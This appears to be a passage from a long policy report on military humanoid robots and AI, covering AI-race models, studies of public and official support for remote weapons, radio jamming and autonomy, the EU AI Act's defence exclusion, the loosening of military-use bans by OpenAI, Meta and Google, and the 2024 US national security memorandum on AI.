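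People on opposite sides of the debate can use this formula. Someone who wants the United States to stay well ahead of China can argue that a bigger lead allows more safety. But $\Delta$ is a lead in capability, so a state that gets ahead by skipping tests lowers its $s$ without changing $\Delta$.

Surprisingly, knowing more also makes the race in this model more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities each between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. It rises to about 83% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

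Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, worries about the opposite problem. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that rivals can count each other's tanks but can't easily tell whose software is better, and that a government that overrates its own might start a war. The two views are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with how carefully rivals build a technology, while Scharre is concerned with whether those rivals go to war.

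### Where robots don't fit the model

The assumption that one winner takes everything fits robots worst. If one army fields a humanoid first, its enemy can capture the robot, copy it, or blow it up with a cheap drone. Coming second by a year would hurt, but it wouldn't usually settle a war. The formula doesn't strictly apply when the prize is split, but an army probably still has less reason to skip tests when it gains less by being first.

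The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for both teams, whereas a malfunctioning humanoid hurts whoever is near it. The army that built it has a strong reason to test it if its own soldiers would suffer most of the harm, but may suffer very little itself if the robot shoots a family in a foreign city. The model may therefore overestimate the danger to an army's own troops and underestimate the danger to civilians.

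Another assumption in the paper is that safety work only slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is true of robots. A humanoid that falls down the stairs is both dangerous and useless, so engineers will work on its balance however intense the competition is. The trade-off between safety and speed is much greater for features that protect other people without helping the mission, such as checking whether a man in a doorway is trying to surrender.

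Finally, the teams choose only once, while armies can watch a rival and slow down or speed up in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. A joint slowdown can be stable, and is more likely to be if safety research moves fast, the danger is high and the firms care about the distant future. But under the paper's simplest assumption about how danger grows, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

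### How people behave in a race

These models assume players who calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

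The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's behaviour did, and in the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this evidence is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the fullest model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies heavily on it. If the results hold up, a video of a rival's untested robot could make an army more careless than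 a general who likes taking risks would.

### Is there an arms race?

Several experts reject the idea of an AI arms race. At a 2019 presidential debate, the candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States was "in the process of potentially losing the AI arms race to China". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied that a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better than an arms race approach. Scharre (2021) wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that "There is no AI arms race".

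The term "arms race" usually means that rivals' military spending is growing unusually fast because each is reacting to the other. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, which doesn't look like an arms race. He calls the contest an "adoption competition" instead. In his view, the countries that gained most from past military inventions were those that worked out how to use them, and these weren't always the countries that had them first or had the best versions. This weakens the argument that an army must skip trials to keep up, because trials are a large part of how soldiers learn what a robot is good for.

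Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous, though. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he argued that the real danger for each country was believing in a race, because that belief would lead everyone to rush unsafe AI into use. He also accepts that there could be an arms race in speed. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked what the Pentagon should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Navy ships have had an automatic mode for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because several missiles at once may leave people too little time to respond. Scharre expects machines to take over more of the fighting in this way, though over decades. He fears "flash wars" that escalate before anyone can stop them, like the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in financial markets.

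The speed argument is weaker for humanoids than for missile defence. According to WIBC, Foundation's robot moves at up to 1.7 metres per second, about the pace of a brisk walk. An army can usually get a person's approval before such a robot attacks a building. The pressure to drop human approval will be strongest once the robot is inside and someone raises a gun, because there is no time to ask.

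*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concerns AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, but its objection to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma also applies to robots. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, so each side treats the other's decision as fixed. This reasoning fails if a country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race, for instance because Chinese officials see American interviews about winning the race. Racing may then bring about what the country feared.

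Rivals' progress can also look greater than it is. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force analysts warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which helped to justify more spending on missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the Americans. Extending the racing model to cover false beliefs suggests that such a mistake could reduce safety. At an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.125 instead of 0.25.

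Much of the public evidence on humanoids comes from shows. CBN's example of China's rapid progress is the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where more than 2,000 robots competed in races, fights and sports. The games are good evidence that Chinese companies can build many robots that stay upright, but much weaker evidence that any of them could search a house under fire. Nobody has shown that warnings about Chinese humanoids are as inflated as the missile gap was, but they often come from people who sell robots.

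### Weapons that soldiers won't use

Commanders may resist untested weapons anyway. Scharre says senior American officers generally want to keep humans in the loop because they have the same healthy scepticism about AI as anyone who has used it. They also have reasons from experience. In 2003, malfunctioning Patriot launchers shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2007, the US Army sent three small tracked robots with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq, but no public record shows that they ever fired at anyone.

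An army gains little by fielding a robot a year early if its soldiers don't trust it enough to use it. Testing could even be a military advantage, since an army can give harder jobs to robots it trusts. This is probably the best reply to the claim that safety and speed always conflict, and it explains why armies test weapons even when no outside body requires it.

But it protects some people much better than others. Soldiers will quickly notice if a robot tends to point its rifle at them, but they may never find out that it shot the wrong person in a house they didn't enter. Distrust also fades when the alternative is bad enough. A platoon that has just lost four people in a stairwell may accept a robot it would have refused a month earlier.

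### Saving one's own soldiers

Keeping soldiers out of danger is a strong reason to build robots. Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, told CBN that Hegseth wants to send machines "in the place of manpower". LeBlanc says people find a battlefield Terminator scary until they consider that the alternative is "someone's son or daughter".

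Protecting soldiers becomes a reason to loosen restrictions when a safety review delays equipment that could save them. Suppose an army loses ten soldiers a month searching houses, and a robot could prevent half of those deaths. During a six-month safety review, 30 soldiers would die whom the robot could have saved. The review is still worth having if it catches a fault that would have killed more than 30 people. But the army can name the soldiers who died during the review and can't name the people the review saved, so even sincere officials will tend to undervalue it.

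Peter Singer, an American writer on military robots, warns that unmanned systems let politicians "avoid the political consequences of the condolence letter", in a passage quoted by the political scientist Walsh. If voters object to wars mainly because their own soldiers die in them, robots could make it easier to start wars and to drop restrictions on the robots.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) later tested the first half of this in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 US adults to imagine being the defence secretary and compare five pairs of planned attacks. The weapon, target, aim, chance of success, risk to civilians and reaction abroad all varied at random. People preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops, and the difference was about as large as the effect of a good chance of success. They didn't clearly prefer drones to crewed aircraft.

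In a second experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 adults and another 1,202 recruited online read a mock news story about a planned American attack on al Qaeda camps in Yemen. Depending on the version, the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. In the online group they were 35% to 37% lower, depending on the controls used. Readers expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but not a lower chance of success or more civilian deaths, which suggests that the risk to American troops reduced support.

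Walsh and Schulzke call the effect fairly small, and many people supported the attack whoever carried it out. The effect may still matter more for humanoids than for drones, because a drone often replaces a pilot, whom Americans already consider safe, while a humanoid would replace an infantry soldier.

Two years later, Walsh helped to undermine the finding in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020). People who read that the government plans to use drones may infer other things from that choice, for instance that the place is especially dangerous for troops. In three new experiments, people learned that the weather had determined the choice of weapon, and support for the drone strike and the ground attack no longer differed. The original difference may therefore have had less to do with soldiers' safety than it seemed.

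Another weakness of most of these studies is that they ask Americans about terrorists. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that such targets may artificially raise approval. Its experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China found that the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons, but the type of enemy did not. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, tested a scenario on Russians and found that robots had no significant effect on their support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence.

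The evidence that robots make the public keener on war is weak, but the evidence about officials is stronger. Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, had national security professionals play matching wargames and concluded that they use force more often when drones can replace crewed aircraft, but that the crises that follow escalate less. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, illustrates the reasoning with the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured the pilot, Gary Powers, and the incident wrecked a summit. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because there would have been no pilot to imprison.

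A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, objects that Lin-Greenberg never adds the two effects together. More frequent but smaller clashes could still mean more violence overall. They could also mean more occasions on which a government wants to use its robots before the reviews are finished.

### What happened to the rules for drones

In its drone campaign in Pakistan, the United States loosened its rules for a weapon that put none of its own people at risk. Human pilots flew the drones from far away, so the case concerns remote weapons and not AI. Until 2008, according to Walsh and Schulzke, the United States attacked only when it had located a particular militant leader. In early 2008 it began to allow "signature strikes" on unidentified groups of armed men who looked or behaved like militants, provided that no civilians were nearby. The number of strikes rose from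 four in 2007 to 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010.

The new rule wasn't the only cause. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly and losing support at home, and drones offered a way to keep attacking without losing more Americans. That fits Singer's fear quite well, with the pressure coming from officials rather than the public. After criticism of civilian deaths in Pakistan, the government tightened its procedures in early 2012, and strikes fell to 48 that year. They had already dropped to 73 in 2011, so the new procedures can't explain the whole decline.

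### Could robots spare civilians?

Some people think taking soldiers out of danger would protect civilians as well. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued since the 2000s that a robot could behave better than a frightened soldier because it doesn't need to shoot in self-defence. A soldier who opens a door and sees a dark shape may have half a second to decide whether to shoot. A robot can wait to see whether the shape is holding a gun or a phone, even when the same delay could get a soldier killed.

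A small calculation shows why this could matter a lot. Let $p$ be the probability that the person in the room is about to shoot, $L$ the loss if they do, and $C$ the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. Firing at once does less expected harm than waiting if

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

A soldier who values his own life and a civilian's equally should fire once $p$ is above 50%. If the army thinks losing a robot is only a hundredth as bad as killing a civilian, the robot should hold fire until $p$ is above 99%.

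This argument supports sending a machine through the door, but it gives little reason to let the machine decide to shoot, because a person operating it from outside isn't in danger either and can wait just as long. It also depends on the army programming the robot to wait. An army with few robots, or with soldiers walking right behind them, will want a lower threshold, and only a rule will stop it from setting one, so securing Arkin's benefit requires a safety restriction. The software must also estimate $p$ correctly, because a robot that acts on a mistaken 99% estimate still kills someone.

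Drones provide a rough test, since their pilots don't need to defend themselves. Walsh and Schulzke report the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate that civilians made up between 11% and 39% of the people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan. Removing the need for self-defence is therefore far from enough to protect civilians when the attackers don't know who they are looking at, though the figures don't show whether ground raids in the same places would have killed more civilians or fewer.

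The public might hold robots to a higher standard. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people who had been led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret and less satisfaction than people who had expected more, even though the number of deaths was the same. Voters may therefore be less forgiving of robots' mistakes if their government has promised that the robots will be precise.

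### Too few recruits

Robots appeal to armies that are running out of people. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* found that the Russian military wants uncrewed systems to replace soldiers, not just help them, partly to reduce losses and partly to rely less on manpower.

South Korea has the clearest demographic problem. It conscripts young men and has the lowest birth rate of any large country. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of 20-year-old men fell by about 30%, to 230,000, and the armed forces shrank by about a fifth, to 450,000. Raising the birth rate now would not add any 20-year-olds until the 2040s. But South Korea could also conscript women or lengthen army service, which at 18 months is half as long as in 1953. Using robots instead would be a political choice, though perhaps a sensible one.

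A shortage of recruits gives an army a reason to loosen human control over armed robots. If every robot needs its own operator, 100 robots need 100 operators, plus mechanics, so the army saves lives but hardly any manpower. To need fewer soldiers, it has to have each one run several robots. One soldier can't watch ten video feeds closely enough to start every attack himself, so the army will be tempted to put him "on the loop" instead, where the robots start attacks and he supervises and can stop them.

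This pressure is much weaker for unarmed work. One person can probably supervise ten robots that carry boxes, refuel vehicles or patrol a fence and call for help, and none of these jobs requires looser rules on weapons. They take up a large share of any army's people, so South Korea could replace a good many conscripts before it had to decide whether a robot may shoot without permission. For now, a humanoid that needs as much operator help as NASA's Valkyrie did is more likely to worsen the manpower problem.

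### Jammed radio links

A remotely operated robot sends video to its operator and receives commands back. An enemy can break this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Over open ground, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the strength of the jamming $J$ relative to the operator's signal $S$ at the robot is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2,$$

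where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the two transmitters and $d_J$ and $d_S$ their distances from the robot. If the operator is a kilometre away and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres away, the noise arrives 100 times as strong as the commands. Better radios can resist by switching frequencies or aiming their signal, but the attacking robot is usually closer to the enemy than to its own side, which favours the jammer.

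Jamming is the most practical argument for autonomy. The war in Ukraine shows both how strongly jamming pushes armies towards autonomy and how much they can do without it. Both sides jam heavily, yet Scharre said in October 2025 that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were still mostly under remote control. Ukraine had achieved a hit rate of more than 80% with cheap precision systems by February 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, but that figure doesn't show how many of the systems faced jamming or how many steered themselves.

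One solution to jamming in Ukraine is a drone that trails a long fibre-optic cable, which carries a signal that jammers can't block. Another is a drone that flies the last stretch by itself after its operator has picked the target. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous.

Neither solution works as well for a humanoid searching a house. A cable catches on doors and furniture, and the operator can't pick targets in advance because nobody knows who is inside. If the link fails on the stairs, the robot will keep its balance because that software runs on board. It then has to stop, walk back out, keep searching without firing, or keep searching and select its own targets. Only the last option makes it an autonomous weapon, while the others just need good navigation.

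A robot that holds fire when it loses its link may be destroyed, and the people in the house will know that someone is coming. If the army has hostages or wounded soldiers inside, the delay could kill them, and a commander would have a serious reason to want a robot that can fight without a link. But in an ordinary search, the army loses a machine and sends in another.

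## Defence exemptions and the end of company bans, 2023 to early 2025

Between 2023 and early 2025, European lawmakers finished a general law on AI that exempts armies, and three large American companies narrowed or dropped the bans on military use in their usage policies. The law and the policies cover the kind of AI model that directs a humanoid's movements, so these changes affect humanoids even though none was specifically about robots.

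### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy requirements on others that it classes as high-risk. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it became law in 2024. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so it also covers private contractors working for an army.

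The word "exclusively" refers to the purpose of the sale or use, not the design of the machine. An armoured humanoid that guards a bank therefore falls under the Act, while an unmodified warehouse humanoid that an army buys and uses only for its own supplies may not.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory note that guides courts but has no binding force of its own, deals with systems that have several purposes or change from one to another. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act. The Act doesn't cover an army's military use of a system, even one sold only for civilian purposes. But if an army lends its robots for a flood rescue, even for a week, the Act applies to them, and whoever uses them in the rescue must make sure that they comply. Rescuers are unlikely to start that paperwork during a flood, so the rule probably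 works only if the army bought compliant robots in the first place.

The recital's legal reason is that these matters belong to the member states. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each state, and defence policy has its own chapter in the treaty. The recital adds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That is a good argument for armed robots, because the law of war governs whom they may shoot, but a much weaker one for a robot that carries water, because the law of war doesn't cover what happens to a bystander when someone presses the robot's emergency stop. Member states can write their own rules for such robots, but the Act doesn't require them to.

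The military exclusion needed little lobbying because the European Commission had included one in its first draft in April 2021, for AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The main dispute was over a national security exclusion, which national governments wanted to add, with France among the most insistent. Civil liberties groups objected that a government could then label the surveillance of migrants or protesters "national security" and avoid the Act's rules. The final wording of Article 2(3) dates from the last stage of the negotiations, according to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog.

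The article's main objection is that the exclusion goes against earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state ordering telephone companies to hand over data could not escape EU law just by invoking national security. In 2021 it ruled that EU limits on working hours can apply to a soldier's ordinary guard duty, though not to military operations. On that reasoning, the EU could perhaps have applied its safety duties to a company that sells an army a robot for its storerooms, while exempting robots used in combat. The article also points out that the Act excludes national security but covers public security, and that the two are hard to tell apart. A police robot that patrols a railway station after a terrorist threat could serve either.

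The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Article 3 excludes national defence in a single sentence, without the word "exclusively" or any rule for mixed uses. The negotiators had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 founding statute excludes national defence from its work. The treaty is slightly stricter about activities that protect national security, which states may exempt but which are still supposed to respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty places its duties on states, so the EU Act is a much greater concern for robot makers.

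### One humanoid, three buyers

Suppose a company sells the same humanoid to a warehouse, a police force and an army, all in the EU. The robot has software trained to stop it before it hits someone. EU machinery law requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety depends on that kind of software, and this requirement makes the robot high-risk under the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The maker must therefore manage the robot's risks throughout its life, test it, document how it works, report serious incidents, and build it to keep logs and let people oversee and stop it.

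| Buyer | Maker's duties under the Act | Buyer's duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | All the high-risk duties | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the robot, keep its logs for at least six months, tell the workers before using it |
| Police force | The same | The same, plus strict limits on live facial recognition in public places |
| Army, buying the same model | Probably the same, because the company also sells the model to civilians | None |
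| Army, buying a version made only for armies | None | None |

Under the EU AI Act, the police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. The Act would impose no obligations on an army that bought the same robot as the police and ran the same software on a crowd.

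The duties that apply to the army's copy of the civilian model are less certain than the recital suggests. EU product law generally treats each item as a separate sale, so a lawyer could argue that the 50 robots delivered to the barracks were "exclusively" for military purposes, even if the rest of the production line went to civilian buyers. In practice, the maker would be unlikely to remove the safety features from 50 robots to test that argument. EU machinery law also gives it a reason to keep them, because the exemption there covers machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and a warehouse robot isn't one.

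A company that sells mostly to armies has a different incentive, because it can offer a military version with nearly the same hardware and software and skip all the Act's duties. Any protection for soldiers and the people around them then depends on the army's own rules and whatever limits the AI's suppliers have set. Three of the biggest suppliers were changing their limits around the time the Act became law.

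### OpenAI narrows its ban, January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, the policy of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples of banned uses with a high risk of physical harm. The rewritten policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI didn't announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

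OpenAI first said it wanted to make the policy clearer and more readable. The new text may be easier to read, but it is much less clear about military use. When asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say. He later said, more convincingly, that OpenAI wanted to work on some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the old wording made them harder to discuss.

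OpenAI still prohibited everyone, including armies, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. Both versions of the policy therefore banned a humanoid rifleman. A humanoid that carries stretchers for an army was arguably banned under the old policy but allowed under the new one. It is less clear whether the new policy allowed a humanoid that carries ammunition. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for systems that support military operations without involving weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems it depends on.

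Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, saw a shift from safety to legality. Developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful, so a company that asks only whether a use is legal has given up most of its say over how armies use its products. Her point also applies to the other two companies. It may be a bit unfair to OpenAI in January 2024, which still banned even the lawful use of weapons. But it is unclear how much the old ban achieved. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

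Many employees seem not to have grasped what the change allowed until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker. OpenAI would train its models on Anduril's data about hostile drones to help American and allied forces detect and stop them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by the Washington Post, staff asked how the company would keep the technology from being used against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down the implications of working with an arms manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Managers replied that the work was purely defensive, that elected governments need good technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees countered that the United States also arms authoritarian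 allies.

OpenAI signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over it, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

### Meta makes an exception, November 2024

Meta, the owner of Facebook, loosened its policy without changing the wording of its ban on military use. Anyone can download its Llama models, subject to conditions. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", as well as espionage and the development of weapons. It also forbids using Llama to operate heavy machinery, which might rule out some large robots even in a civilian factory.

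In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Anduril and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Some of the work Clegg (2024) described in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* was mundane. The software company Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Other work was much closer to combat. Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested (Fortune, 2024), was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

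Clegg's main reason was competition with China. He expected one family of freely available models to become the world's standard, as the Linux operating system did, and argued that it should be American. Meta would also benefit if that standard were Llama. Fortune saw the announcement mainly as an attempt to establish Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one, though Meta could have had both motives.

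Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. They hoped to use it for intelligence analysis and, later, for training and command decisions, according to GZERO Media. The report is very unlikely to have caused Meta's decision, because recruiting more than a dozen partner companies takes longer than three days, but it may have affected the timing. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that once someone has downloaded a model, the company can't see what goes into it or comes out. The ban therefore restrained those who cared about Meta's permission, such as Lockheed Martin, but did little to stop a foreign army. That is a fair argument for letting one's own side use the model too, but it is also an argument against publishing such a model at all, which Clegg didn't discuss.

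The military ban still applied to anyone Meta had not exempted, and Meta repeated it in 2025 in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Government agencies and their partners can ask for permission, which Meta considers case by case. Clegg's announcement didn't list any uses that remained forbidden to the approved agencies and contractors. He wrote that states should use AI ethically and in line with international law, and cited a non-binding political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed. According to AIhub (2024), Meta gave similar exceptions to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2025 it offered Llama to more allies and worked with Anduril to develop headsets for American soldiers.

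### Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025

Google made the clearest change of the three. On 4 February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the 2018 promise about weapons. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported.

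Google gave two reasons for the change in *Responsible AI*, the statement that announced it. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and countries were now competing for leadership in AI, a competition democracies should win. The first reason explains why Google might want to sell ordinary AI services to an army, as it does to a hospital. It doesn't explain why Google could no longer promise not to build weapons, because a company can supply general-purpose software and still decline to design a targeting system. Only the second reason bears on weapons, and robot makers appeal to the same fear of a faster rival.

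Google's old *AI Principles* were also less strict than many people thought. Under them, Google was to consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building something specially for a customer, a distinction the 2025 statement keeps. The old principles also did not stop Google from having military customers. TIME reported in 2024 that Google was supplying cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. Google said its contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

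This upset employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to investigate whether armies and arms makers were using its cloud, cut off their access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to keep them out in future. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. By August, according to four people who spoke to TIME, Google had met none of the letter's requests. Less than a year after the letter, Google dropped the principles that the signers had cited.

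The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some employees of Google and its parent company, objected that Google had consulted neither its staff nor the public. Human Rights Watch said it was never clear how closely Google followed its old principles, but that employees could at least quote them when they protested, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. Employees had done so in 2022, for example, over the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

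Google's terms of service still banned illegal uses, and its acceptable use policy banned using its products for violence that can cause death or injury. Several employees told TIME that Google can see little of what government customers do on its systems, so it might be unable to tell whether they were breaking that rule. Google didn't reply when Computer Weekly asked whether the company would set any limits on military applications. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and DeepMind's British staff began a campaign to form a union.

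### Whether law and company policy moved for the same reasons

Governments mostly did not loosen AI safety rules for defence. The EU's military exclusion dates from 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI a matter of national rivalry for most politicians. It reflects European governments' long-standing reluctance to let the EU regulate their armed forces. The exclusion removed no existing protection, because no EU law on AI had bound armies before, though critics can fairly say that the EU missed a chance to restrain military AI.

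The companies dropped existing limits. Google and Meta justified this mainly by competition with authoritarian states, and OpenAI's managers used the same argument after their staff complained. All three also stood to gain a very large customer. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that Google's change suggested that military AI could be very profitable. The public statements can't show how much money mattered compared with patriotism, and for most executives both probably favoured dropping the limits.

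Lawmakers and companies both ended up relying on international law. The EU's recital calls it the more appropriate framework for military AI, Google promises to respect it, and Clegg appealed to it. Each could reasonably assume that someone else was checking, but few states are known to carry out Article 36 reviews of new weapons. A European army that bought an American AI model in the spring of 2025 had no duties under the AI Act and fewer under the supplier's policy than it would have had in 2023. It was bound mostly by its own rules and its government's view of the law.

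### Speed and prohibitions in the same memorandum

The Biden administration feared the same rivals as Google and Meta, but it still wrote new limits. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum (NSM-25) on AI in national security systems. *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, states that the United States risks losing ground to competitors if it doesn't adopt AI quickly. The memorandum gave officials 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days of the signing, the group had to recommend ways to speed up purchases and make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete. The memorandum also ordered agencies to approve AI for national security systems faster.

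With the memorandum, the administration published a framework of rules, which AGORA also reproduces. The framework prohibited nine uses of AI, and no official could waive the prohibitions. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They also could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Before starting a use that the framework classed as "high-impact", an agency had to assess its risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions and train the operators, partly so that they wouldn't trust the system too much. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

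Several of these rules might have applied to an American unit that sent an unarmed humanoid into a house. If the robot's software identified a wanted man in real time from his face alone so that soldiers could seize him, the framework presumed the use to be high-impact. If the software also estimated how many civilians were inside, to help a commander decide whether to bomb the house, the framework prohibited that use unless the software had been rigorously tested and trained people oversaw the estimate. A robot that carried a rifle and chose whom to shoot came under Directive 3000.09 instead, because the framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's existing policy.

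Only an agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements for high-impact uses. Each waiver had to be in writing and lasted at most a year unless renewed. The officer had to report it to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days, and each department had to publish its total number of waivers every year. The deputy defence secretary's waiver of the senior review under Directive 3000.09 has no such time limit.

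Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that the rules would make the government faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said in a speech described in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024). Officials often put off a use when they don't know whether it is allowed, and with a short list of forbidden uses they know they can go ahead with the rest. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 rested on much the same idea. Nobody has published figures showing whether NSM-25 sped anything up, but the argument is plausible, and it weakens the claim that countries must choose between limits and speed.

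However, the limits were not very strict. Some of them prohibited only "unlawful" conduct, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, which agencies were already barred from doing. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks, without independent oversight. Because a president had set the limits rather than Congress, the next president could remove them without a vote.

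## Commercial humanoids and public safety rules, 2024 to 2026

Most humanoids go to civilian buyers such as factories, laboratories and entertainment companies, and an army that buys the same models also gets their civilian safety features. But nobody has finished writing the safety rules for robots that balance on two legs, so a defence exemption doesn't yet remove many requirements.

### What civilian humanoids can do

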